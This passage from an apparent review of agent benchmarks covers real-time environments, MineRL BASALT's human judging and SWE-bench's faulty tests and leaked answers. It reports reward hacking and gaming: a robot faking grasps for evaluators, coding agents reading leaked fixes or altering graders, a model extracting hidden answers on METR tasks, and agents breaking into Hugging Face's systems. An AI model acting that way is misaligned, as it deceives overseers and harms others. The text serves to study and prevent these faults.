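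Results on tasks without Universe's remote desktop support the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes how learning stagnates on web tasks when an agent can't find a successful sequence of actions, which is hard because one mistake can ruin the whole sequence. According to *AgentStudio*, language-model agents had gradually solved simple web environments of this kind by 2024. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because some of the later agents had other help. SeeClick, for example, learned from 50 successful demonstrations of each task.

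AndroidEnv also ran in real time, but it took its rewards from app logs and system events instead of the screen. Toyama and colleagues trained six standard algorithms on it from scratch. Nearly all learned a simple catching game, but none learned anything useful on blockinger, a game that combines rare rewards, time pressure and complicated gestures. Reliable rewards were not enough to make the hard tasks learnable, though the experiment can't separate the effect of real time from that of the lack of pretrained knowledge.

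Karpathy's explanation fits the games less well. A racing game gives frequent rewards, so an agent can learn it from nothing, as Neon Race showed. The starter agent also learned Pong in the emulator but struggled over a long network connection, most likely because of lag. Universe's design therefore probably held back agents on the games, while the algorithms of 2016 would have failed at the web tasks even in a perfectly controllable environment. Karpathy was also recalling, nine years later, the part of the project he worked on, and OpenAI gave its explanation while announcing a replacement that fixed the technical faults it listed.

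### Real time as a setting

Language models supply the missing knowledge, but they take much longer to choose an action than the 10 milliseconds OpenAI's 2016 agent needed, so running in real time handicaps them more than it did Universe's agents. A model that needs three seconds per action misses 180 frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second. Delay also matters in ordinary software, where a person may be waiting for the result. OSWorld-Human, a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, found that they took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary.

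Two platforms from 2026 deliberately bring back real time. *ROAR*, a benchmark built on multiplayer shooting games, runs the game and each agent in separate threads, so nothing waits for a slow agent. *ROAR* argues that the usual Gym interface removes the advantage of being quick by making fast agents wait for the slowest. *Gym-Anything-RT* pairs each of 100 real-time minigames with a version that isn't in real time, and its adjustable clock lets researchers vary how long an agent has to respond to the same task. This shows whether an agent fails because it is too slow or because it can't do the task even with unlimited time.

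A designer can add the same control to an environment that normally waits for the agent:

```python
class ThinkingTime(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, frames, idle=0):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.frames, self.idle = frames, idle

    def step(self, action):
        total = 0.0
        for a in [self.idle] * self.frames + [action]:
            obs, r, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(a)
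            total += r
            if terminated or truncated:
                break
        return obs, total, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper runs the game for `frames` steps with an idle action before each new action takes effect, and `frames=0` restores the ordinary environment. Because it counts the delay in game steps instead of seconds, a run gives the same result on fast and slow computers. However, it measures tolerance of a fixed delay and doesn't reward an agent for responding faster. To reward speed, the designer has to convert each measured response time into a number of steps and save those numbers so that others can replay the run.

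## MineRL BASALT: tasks judged by people

In the environments described so far, a program computed the reward, and some agents earned it without doing what the designers wanted, as the circling boat in CoastRunners did. The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competition removed the reward. Contestants received a task description in English, and people judged the results. The tasks take place in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks.

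Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ordinary benchmarks can't test whether an agent has learned a goal from people, because the agent can pick up the goal from the environment. In many Atari games an agent that does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity score well. In an earlier experiment with the hopping robot, an agent given the same reward at every step scored 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's score, because an agent that survives longer also tends to score more. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, so an agent can infer little from the game itself about which one the designer has in mind.

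### Four tasks and one banned shortcut

The table describes the tasks as they stood in 2022.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Starts in | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging, and end the episode inside it | Plains | 3 min |
| MakeWaterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode with a scenic view of it | Mountains | 5 min |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it | Village | 5 min |
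| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, then turn slowly to show it | Village | 12 min |

In both village tasks, the agent must not harm the village. A program could check whether water is flowing, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful or a house matches its neighbours.

Each task is a Gym environment without a reward function. Contestants received recordings of people doing the tasks, with the screen image and the player's action at each of Minecraft's 20 steps per second. In one account, the organisers put the 2022 recordings at over 600 hours. In another, they give 361 hours and 26 million frames, which are consistent at 20 frames per second.

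The only shortcut the rules banned was extracting information from the Minecraft program beyond what the environment supplied, even during training. For example, contestants could not read the game's internal data to reward an agent for being in a village. The rule existed because designers rarely have a perfect simulator of the real world to consult. The organisers inspected the code of the leading entries and retrained those agents, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

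The rules allowed scripted behaviour. Shah and colleagues hoped that scoring entries on all four tasks would favour general methods over hand-coding, but the winners in both years used scripts.

### From comparisons to ratings

The organisers recorded videos of every agent in Minecraft worlds built from seeds reserved for testing. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same seed, then chose the better one or declared a draw. TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich and colleagues published in 2006, converted these judgments into scores.

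TrueSkill represents an agent's skill as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. It also assumes that performance varies from one match to the next, by an amount $\beta$. When agent $w$ beats agent $l$ and draws are ignored, the means change as follows:

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t), \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v(t)$$

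$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{c}, \qquad v(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The factor $v(t)$ is large when the result is a surprise.

With TrueSkill's usual settings, two new agents both start at $\mu = 25$, $\sigma = 8.33$, with $\beta = 4.17$. Then $c = 13.2$, $t = 0$ and $v = 0.80$, so the winner rises by 4.2 points to 29.2 and the loser falls to 20.8. Both standard deviations fall to 7.2. If the same agent wins again, each rating moves by only 1.8 points. If the other agent wins, each rating moves by 5.7 points, and that agent leads by 26.5 to 23.5.

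The organisers chose each new pair of agents to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. To combine the four tasks, they rescaled each agent's rating $x$ using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the ratings on that task:

$$\hat x = \frac{x - m}{\max(s,\,1)}$$

The lower limit of 1 matters when every agent fails in much the same way. Suppose three agents have ratings of 25.2, 25.0 and 24.8, so that $s = 0.2$. Dividing by 0.2 would give the best agent a score of 1.0 for a trivial lead, but dividing by 1 gives it 0.2.

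### What the competitions found

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first competition had about 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, and that ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The organisers supplied a baseline that used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person did in each situation. On MakeWaterfall, the baseline learned to go near waterfalls but typically did not create them. The organisers suggested this was because placing water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. In the 2022 recordings, the average waterfall episode lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps, and pouring the water may take only one step. A network that never pours water can therefore predict almost every action correctly and still fail the task.

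In 2021 the top three teams had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, against −0.21 for the baseline. KAIROS, the winner, combined a learned navigation policy with scripted behaviour, and switched between them using an image classifier trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled pictures. It scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and averaged slightly below zero on the others. The second-placed team, obsidian, learned only from the demonstrations and gave its network a memory, which helped the agent stay near its waterfall after making it.

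The third team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from comparisons but lacked the time to collect any from people. It labelled pairs automatically, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. The team suspected that the comparisons were too easy for the model to learn much about the task from them.

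Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that entries almost doubled in 2022, when 63 teams submitted 504. Contestants could now start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from video and could walk around and explore. The table gives normalised scores, including those of two expert human players.

| Entrant | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
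|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second human player | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| First human player | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline (VPT with behavioural cloning) | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
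| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp used VPT to move around, trained detectors to spot caves, animals and flat ground, and built its houses with scripts for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the situation most like the current one and copied what the person had done. The voggite team gave rare actions more weight in training, which addresses the baseline's problem with the waterfall, and scored 0.43 on that task. GoUp still performed closer to the baseline than to the weaker human player.

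In 2022, KAIROS switched to learning a reward from people's comparisons, which was the kind of research the organisers wanted. KAIROS and KABasalt, which also aimed to learn a reward from preferences, both finished slightly below the baseline but won research prizes. Milani and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the scoring and the purpose of the competition. Stricter rules would have required the organisers to police methods, so they allowed any method and rewarded interesting ideas separately.

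### How far the judges agreed

The organisers released the 2022 judgements as part of the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (*BEDD*; Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains 13,928 demonstration videos and 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents by 65 paid judges. Each comparison includes a written reason and answers to detailed questions, such as which player chose a better place for the waterfall.

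*BEDD* doesn't report how often two judges agree about the same pair of videos, which would measure consistency directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. Judges ranked both human players above every program on all four tasks and the random agent at the bottom, so as a group they could recognise large differences. They declared a draw in 28% of FindCave comparisons and 44% of animal pen comparisons. A draw isn't a disagreement, since two agents that both wander off without building a pen deserve one. The organisers also discarded 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant explanations, even though the workers had passed a Minecraft quiz and had at least 10,000 accepted jobs.

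The detailed questions revealed failures that a pass-or-fail grade would miss. GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players but did much worse on location and picture quality. *BEDD* also recommends using the random agent to check the judges. The random agent should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because it achieves nothing and so does little damage.

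### Cost, delay and repeatability

Human judging is expensive. Shah and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $100 per submission, and the 2022 comparisons cost $14,849, or roughly $4.90 for each comparison kept. If judges prefer one agent to another 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence. Over four tasks, that is 400 comparisons and nearly $2,000. The organisers published the 2022 videos and verdicts so that a researcher with a new agent need not pay to have all the old ones compared again.

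Human evaluation is also slow. In 2021, the final evaluation finished about a week before the conference workshop. Contestants had a public leaderboard in the meantime, but it was based on too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different. Without a reward, contestants also struggled to tell whether a change to their agent had helped. In 2022 the organisers added a practice task, making a diamond shovel, that had an ordinary reward. They think it accounts for part of the increase in submissions.

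Inconsistent judges are a problem mainly when agents are close. The organisers planned to overcome the inconsistency with calibration examples and enough comparisons, but in 2021 they said that a second evaluation might have reordered the top three. In their results, the typical standard deviation of one agent's rating on one task was 0.7. If errors on the four tasks are independent, the average is uncertain by up to 0.35, while the gap between first and third place was 0.12. In 2021, 80% of answers were draws, far more than in 2022, but the agents and the judges both changed between the two years, so the cause is unclear.

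The organisers accept that exact repetition is impossible with human judges, but they expect similar results a second time. The fixed seeds and saved videos help with both. However, the ratings depend on which agents took part, so a score of 0.7 in 2021 can't be compared with 0.7 in 2022. The organisers regard these difficulties as unavoidable because any measure that doesn't rely on people would probably need a formal specification, and the tasks were chosen because they lack one.

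Judges may also care about the wrong things. Shah and colleagues did not see this as a major problem for a competition, where contestants should be trying to satisfy the judges, but said it would matter in real applications.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Experiments on training agents directly from human judgements show how this can go wrong. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model $\hat r$ to the answers while the agent trained to maximise the reward that the model predicted. The model treats the probability that a person prefers clip 1 as

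$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum \hat r_1\right) + \exp\left(\sum \hat r_2\right)}$$

where each sum covers the steps of one clip. If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+e)$, or 73%.

With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. The hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Atari games were harder, and on Q\*bert the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

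Christiano and colleagues removed other sources of information about the goal. They hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because it could learn that falling is bad if it saw episodes end when the robot fell. They also dropped the usual penalty for large joint forces, because a person watching a video can't see forces.

The same limit on what a judge can see let one agent deceive its evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. If a real grasp and a false one look alike on video, judges approve both, the reward model learns to reward both, and the agent has no reason to learn the harder one. More judges wouldn't help, because they would all see the same angle. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in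 the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

BASALT has a partial safeguard of this kind, since the house-building agent must turn around at the end to show all the walls and the roof. Its agents also had little chance to learn to fool the judges, because most of them trained on demonstrations and were judged only at the final evaluation. BASALT's results are therefore little evidence of how reliable its judging would be for an agent trained to win the judges' approval.

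The timing of the feedback matters too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless rallies. A program made these comparisons using the true score, so they contained no errors. But they didn't cover the situations the agent reached as it improved, and later comparisons could correct the reward model.

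### BASALT in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the BASALT tasks, but they don't always have people judge the results. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Mirror on the 2022 seeds and scored it by fixed success criteria instead of human comparisons. Mirror uses a video model, trained on recordings of people, to generate a picture of what should happen next. A second network learns by practice which keys and mouse movements produce it. After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror had the highest success rate on FindCave and MakeWaterfall.

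Ryu and colleagues believe that Mirror is the first agent to succeed at MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. But the 2021 retrospective describes obsidian's agent, which had learned from demonstrations, staying beside a waterfall it had made. That agent had a simpler set of actions, and the two evaluations used different standards, so the claim may hold for the 2022 version of the task. Fixed criteria make such results easier to repeat, but GoUp's badly placed waterfalls would score almost as well as a person's on a success count.

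Other Minecraft research uses goals that are easier to check. For example, *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) tests its agent on mining, killing, crafting and smelting tasks from the MCU suite.

Model judges do not appear to have replaced people on BASALT. *BEDD* proposed automatic evaluation as a quick check during development but still required human judges for final results. Outside BASALT, *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026) describes recent work that uses large vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether an agent has succeeded. The reliability of these models varies with the task. *VoyagerVision* (2025) used a model as critic in a test of Minecraft building, then checked its verdicts by hand. The critic reported 20 successes in 50 attempts, and 18 were genuine. Both errors were among the four pyramids it accepted. *ManiTaskGen*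 (2025), which generates tasks for simulated robots, compared model judges with people and kept people as the main measure for its hardest tasks.

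## Coding tasks for language models: faulty tests, leaked answers and empty submissions

The BASALT organisers relied on human judges because nobody could write a program that recognises a beautiful waterfall. Programming tasks seem to avoid this difficulty because developers already write tests that check whether their code works. Builders of language models have therefore turned many existing software projects into environments that reward passing the tests.

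SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern for later coding tasks. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved by changing the code. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own SWE-bench evaluations, a model receives only the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project from before the change. It doesn't see the tests or the developers' solution, known as the reference patch.

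The agent acts by running commands and editing files, and it observes the output. The reward comes once, at the end, from two groups of tests that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes. Tests in group $F$ fail on the original code and pass after the reference patch, so they check the repair. Tests in group $P$ pass both before and after it, so they check that the rest of the program still works. If $\text{pass}_i$ is 1 when test $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, the reward is

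$$r = \prod_{i \in F \cup P} \text{pass}_i$$

A patch that passes 49 of 50 tests earns nothing.

The harness, the code that builds the model's prompts and carries out its commands, has the same role as the wrappers around Atari games. To compare language models fairly, the SWE-bench maintainers run them all in one small harness. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, because version 2 changed how a model issues commands. The leaderboard shows the version number next to each result.

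Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of these still contain errors.

### Tests that reject correct code

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems, had serious faults.

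| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | In pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails |
| Tests check extra features | 18.8% | In sympy, the tests cover three issues and the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where impossible tasks are concentrated. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be $418/500 = 83.6\%$. The best models were less than three points below that, which left little room to measure further progress.

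Like the missing contact forces in Ant, these faults caused no crashes, and the scores still looked plausible. They arose because the tests were originally written for another purpose. A developer who fixes a bug writes tests for that fix, and colleagues who find the issue unclear can ask questions, but an agent cannot. If such a task is used in training, correct code scores zero, just as no code does, and the agent can raise its reward only by guessing the hidden detail.

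### Tests that accept wrong code

An audit of failures can't find weak tests, because a weak test makes a problem look solved. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give an example from seaborn, a charting library. The issue concerned fitting a curve to data with missing values. The test deleted the same rows from both the $x$ and $y$ columns. One agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, although it fails on any data where only $x$ has missing values.

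*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated additional tests and found 36 SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were too weak and had accepted 345 wrong patches. Zhu and colleagues estimated that about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were affected and that agents' performance was overestimated by about 2% as a result. Correcting this small error changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard because the leading agents' scores were so close.

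The same weakness had a larger effect on KernelBench, which asks models to write fast code for graphics cards. Its tests ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

Passing tests is also weak evidence that anyone would want the code. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, showed project maintainers patches that five models had written and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. As the title of METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) indicates, the maintainers would have rejected many of them (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project).

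### SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks and extra requirements written by people. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

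This time, OpenAI screened all 731 tasks, not only those that models had failed. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks were found to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

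The estimate could be too low, because the reviewers never looked at the 445 tasks that the filter cleared. The 30% of tasks counted as broken are not all impossible, since "broken" includes weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests and others from guessing, memory or leaked answers.

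OpenAI sells models that this benchmark ranks, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures once tasks with weak tests are left out, since weak tests don't make a task unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the problem more often than any other for 9.4% of tasks, and its agents did so for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' total falls to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%.

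Other researchers have since tried to repair the benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro Verified corrected 102 tasks, starting from faults already reported. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a version in which experts audited every task.

### Fixes left in the version history

These projects use Git, a version-control system that stores every past state of a project. An agent on a SWE-bench task was meant to see nothing later than the task's snapshot. But the snapshot sat inside a full copy of the project, which also held thousands of later changes, including the fix, as *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains for similar container images. In 2025, researchers reported that some agents on SWE-bench had read the answer there. Cutting off the network doesn't prevent this, because the answer is already on the agent's disk.

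Coding agents that read a project's future changes have privileged access, much like agents that restore saved emulator states. Go-Explore's developers chose to use that access and described it, but nobody planned for the coding agents to find theirs.

The fix is to delete the later history from the container before the agent starts. *Arctic-SWE* removes every branch, tag and link to a remote copy, then has Git purge whatever is no longer reachable. Earlier history remains, so the agent can still study how the code developed, as a programmer would. Grading still works because the reference patch is stored separately.

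The SWE-bench maintainers cleaned the Verified images, but the same leak remained elsewhere. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found it in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the clean-up code had covered only Python projects. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro scores with and without the later history. The table shows the largest changes reported for SWE-Bench Pro and the results for three of the eight models in the Multilingual comparison.

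| Benchmark | Model | Change after cleaning (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | −6.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | −3.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | −8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 |

Other models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed, so the leak also distorted the ranking. Opus 4.6 opened the fix in 4.67% of tasks but lost 6.87 points, so the rest of the drop must come from other ways of reading the history or from ordinary variation between runs. On Multilingual, a change of 2 points is only six of 300 tasks, which could be chance for a single model, but none of the eight models scored higher after the cleaning.

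A leak does more damage in training, because the agent learns from the reward to look for leaks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this in Qwen3-32B, which tended to read future changes to earn reward when it was trained on uncleaned images. *Arctic-SWE* also calls the behaviour learned rather than incidental.

Answers can also remain outside the version history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered solutions from installed copies of the project and from leftover build files. An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback text, tool results or error messages. After cleaning the history in one set of tasks, the researchers found that 24 of 66 sessions still obtained the repository or the fix from GitHub, so they restricted which sites each container could reach.

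The benchmark is supposed to show whether a model can repair a bug that nobody has repaired yet, so an agent shouldn't see later changes to the code, which a programmer at work couldn't read. Searching for a published fix is less clear-cut, because sensible programmers do look for existing fixes. It is reasonable when the instructions allow it, so the designer has to say in the task whether the agent may search.

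### Empty submissions

An empty patch always fails on SWE-bench, because the tests in group $F$ fail on unmodified code. Some other benchmarks lack this protection. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and checks whether the company's database ends in the right state. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

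Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent, applying the weak-baseline method that exposed SMAC. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. On a scale where doing nothing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, GPT-4o's result is

$$\frac{35 - 38}{100 - 38} \approx -0.05$$

GPT-4o's agent may still have understood the rules better than an agent that never reads them, since it had to attempt the tasks that require a change and could make mistakes on the ones that call for a refusal. The total score can't show whether it did. A designer could report the two kinds of task separately, or pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the agent should grant.

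Another trivial agent passed 40% of the airline tasks by printing everything in the database, because some checks only looked for particular text in the reply. In WebArena, the language model that graded some answers accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "not applicable".

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for agents. Seven had faults in how they judged success, and seven had faults in the tasks themselves. The researchers recommend publishing the score of an agent that does nothing on every benchmark, and investigating odd patterns in early trials. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

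Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a benchmark for using a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because the live websites had changed. This understated one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

### What a language model brings to the task

An Atari agent could affect its game only through the joystick. A coding agent can read and change files in its container, and if the grader runs there too, the agent may be able to change the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from its tests. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on it without doing any of the jobs.

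*Maco-RL* protects against this by isolating the test files and restoring them before grading, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* grades each patch in a clean container. In outline:

```python
def grade(task, patch):
    box = new_container(task.image)   # the agent never worked here
    box.apply(patch)
    box.copy_in(task.tests)           # replaces any altered tests
    return float(all(box.run(t) for t in task.tests))
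```

A language model may also have seen the answer in its training data, which includes large amounts of public code, often from the projects that supply these tasks. In the February audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. One problem, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

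OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in Verified. All three could reproduce the reference patch or the exact wording of the task for some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so its questions could have contained hints, and another model checked the strongest cases for them. The audit doesn't report how often the models reproduced this material, so it shows that they had seen some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores.

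*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports that models given almost no information about a project were six times better at finding the files that needed editing on Verified than on comparable benchmarks. Easier tasks could explain part of this gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it because the models had so little information.

A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the pylint test, while a model that fixes the bug without knowing that name fails it. Narrow tests therefore lower some models' scores more than others, so even a comparison on identical tasks can be unfair.

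Researchers could repair CoinRun's test by generating new levels, and they can delete a leaked fix from a container, but they can't easily remove a memorized answer from a trained model. To test that model, they need tasks created after its training data ends or tasks that nobody has published. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch word for word.

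### Three time horizons for one model

A language model can also reason about how the grader works. If it uses that reasoning to pass a task improperly, the researchers have to decide how to score the run.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

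| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The results differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the success rate falls to half. METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/k}$$

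where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success declines. To take invented numbers, let $k = 0.6$. A model that completes 55% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completes 89% has a horizon of about 260 hours. The longer figure is an extrapolation far beyond any task in the test.

None of the three ways to treat a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but may understate its ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it can bias the results, because the model does not cheat at random. In this test, discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

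METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It used the general trend and other scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

On Atari, the choice of time cap could hide the difference between two algorithms. Here, the scoring rule changes the result about 24-fold. METR says the rate of cheating can also depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task, so two groups could measure different cheating rates for the same model.

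The consequences can also reach beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Checking a coding task before use

Two inexpensive tests apply to any task with a reference patch:

```python
for task in tasks:
    assert grade(task, patch="") == 0
    assert grade(task, patch=task.reference_patch) == 1
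```

τ-bench's refusal tasks would fail an equivalent of the first line. The second line catches broken installations and some impossible tasks. Both pylint's and seaborn's tasks would pass, so a designer needs further checks for tests that are too narrow or too weak.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grade an empty submission | Rewards for doing nothing | Weak tests |
| Grade the reference patch | Broken set-ups | Narrow tests, because they were written for this patch |
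| Grade correct fixes by people who have not seen the reference | Narrow tests and missing requirements | Weak tests |
| Grade plausible but wrong fixes | Weak tests | Narrow tests |
| Search the container and all feedback for the reference | Leaked answers | Answers online or in the model's memory |
| Read the highest-scoring runs | Unexpected routes to the reward | Routes that look like ordinary work |

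The search for leaked answers should cover everything the agent can read, including error messages and the project's history. Reading the agent's runs is still worthwhile after the other checks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that agents could cheat on all four of its agent benchmarks through the project history or web searches. The developers cleaned the benchmark images, then had a model and people review the runs. They found no significant cheating.

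## Generated tasks and games for language models

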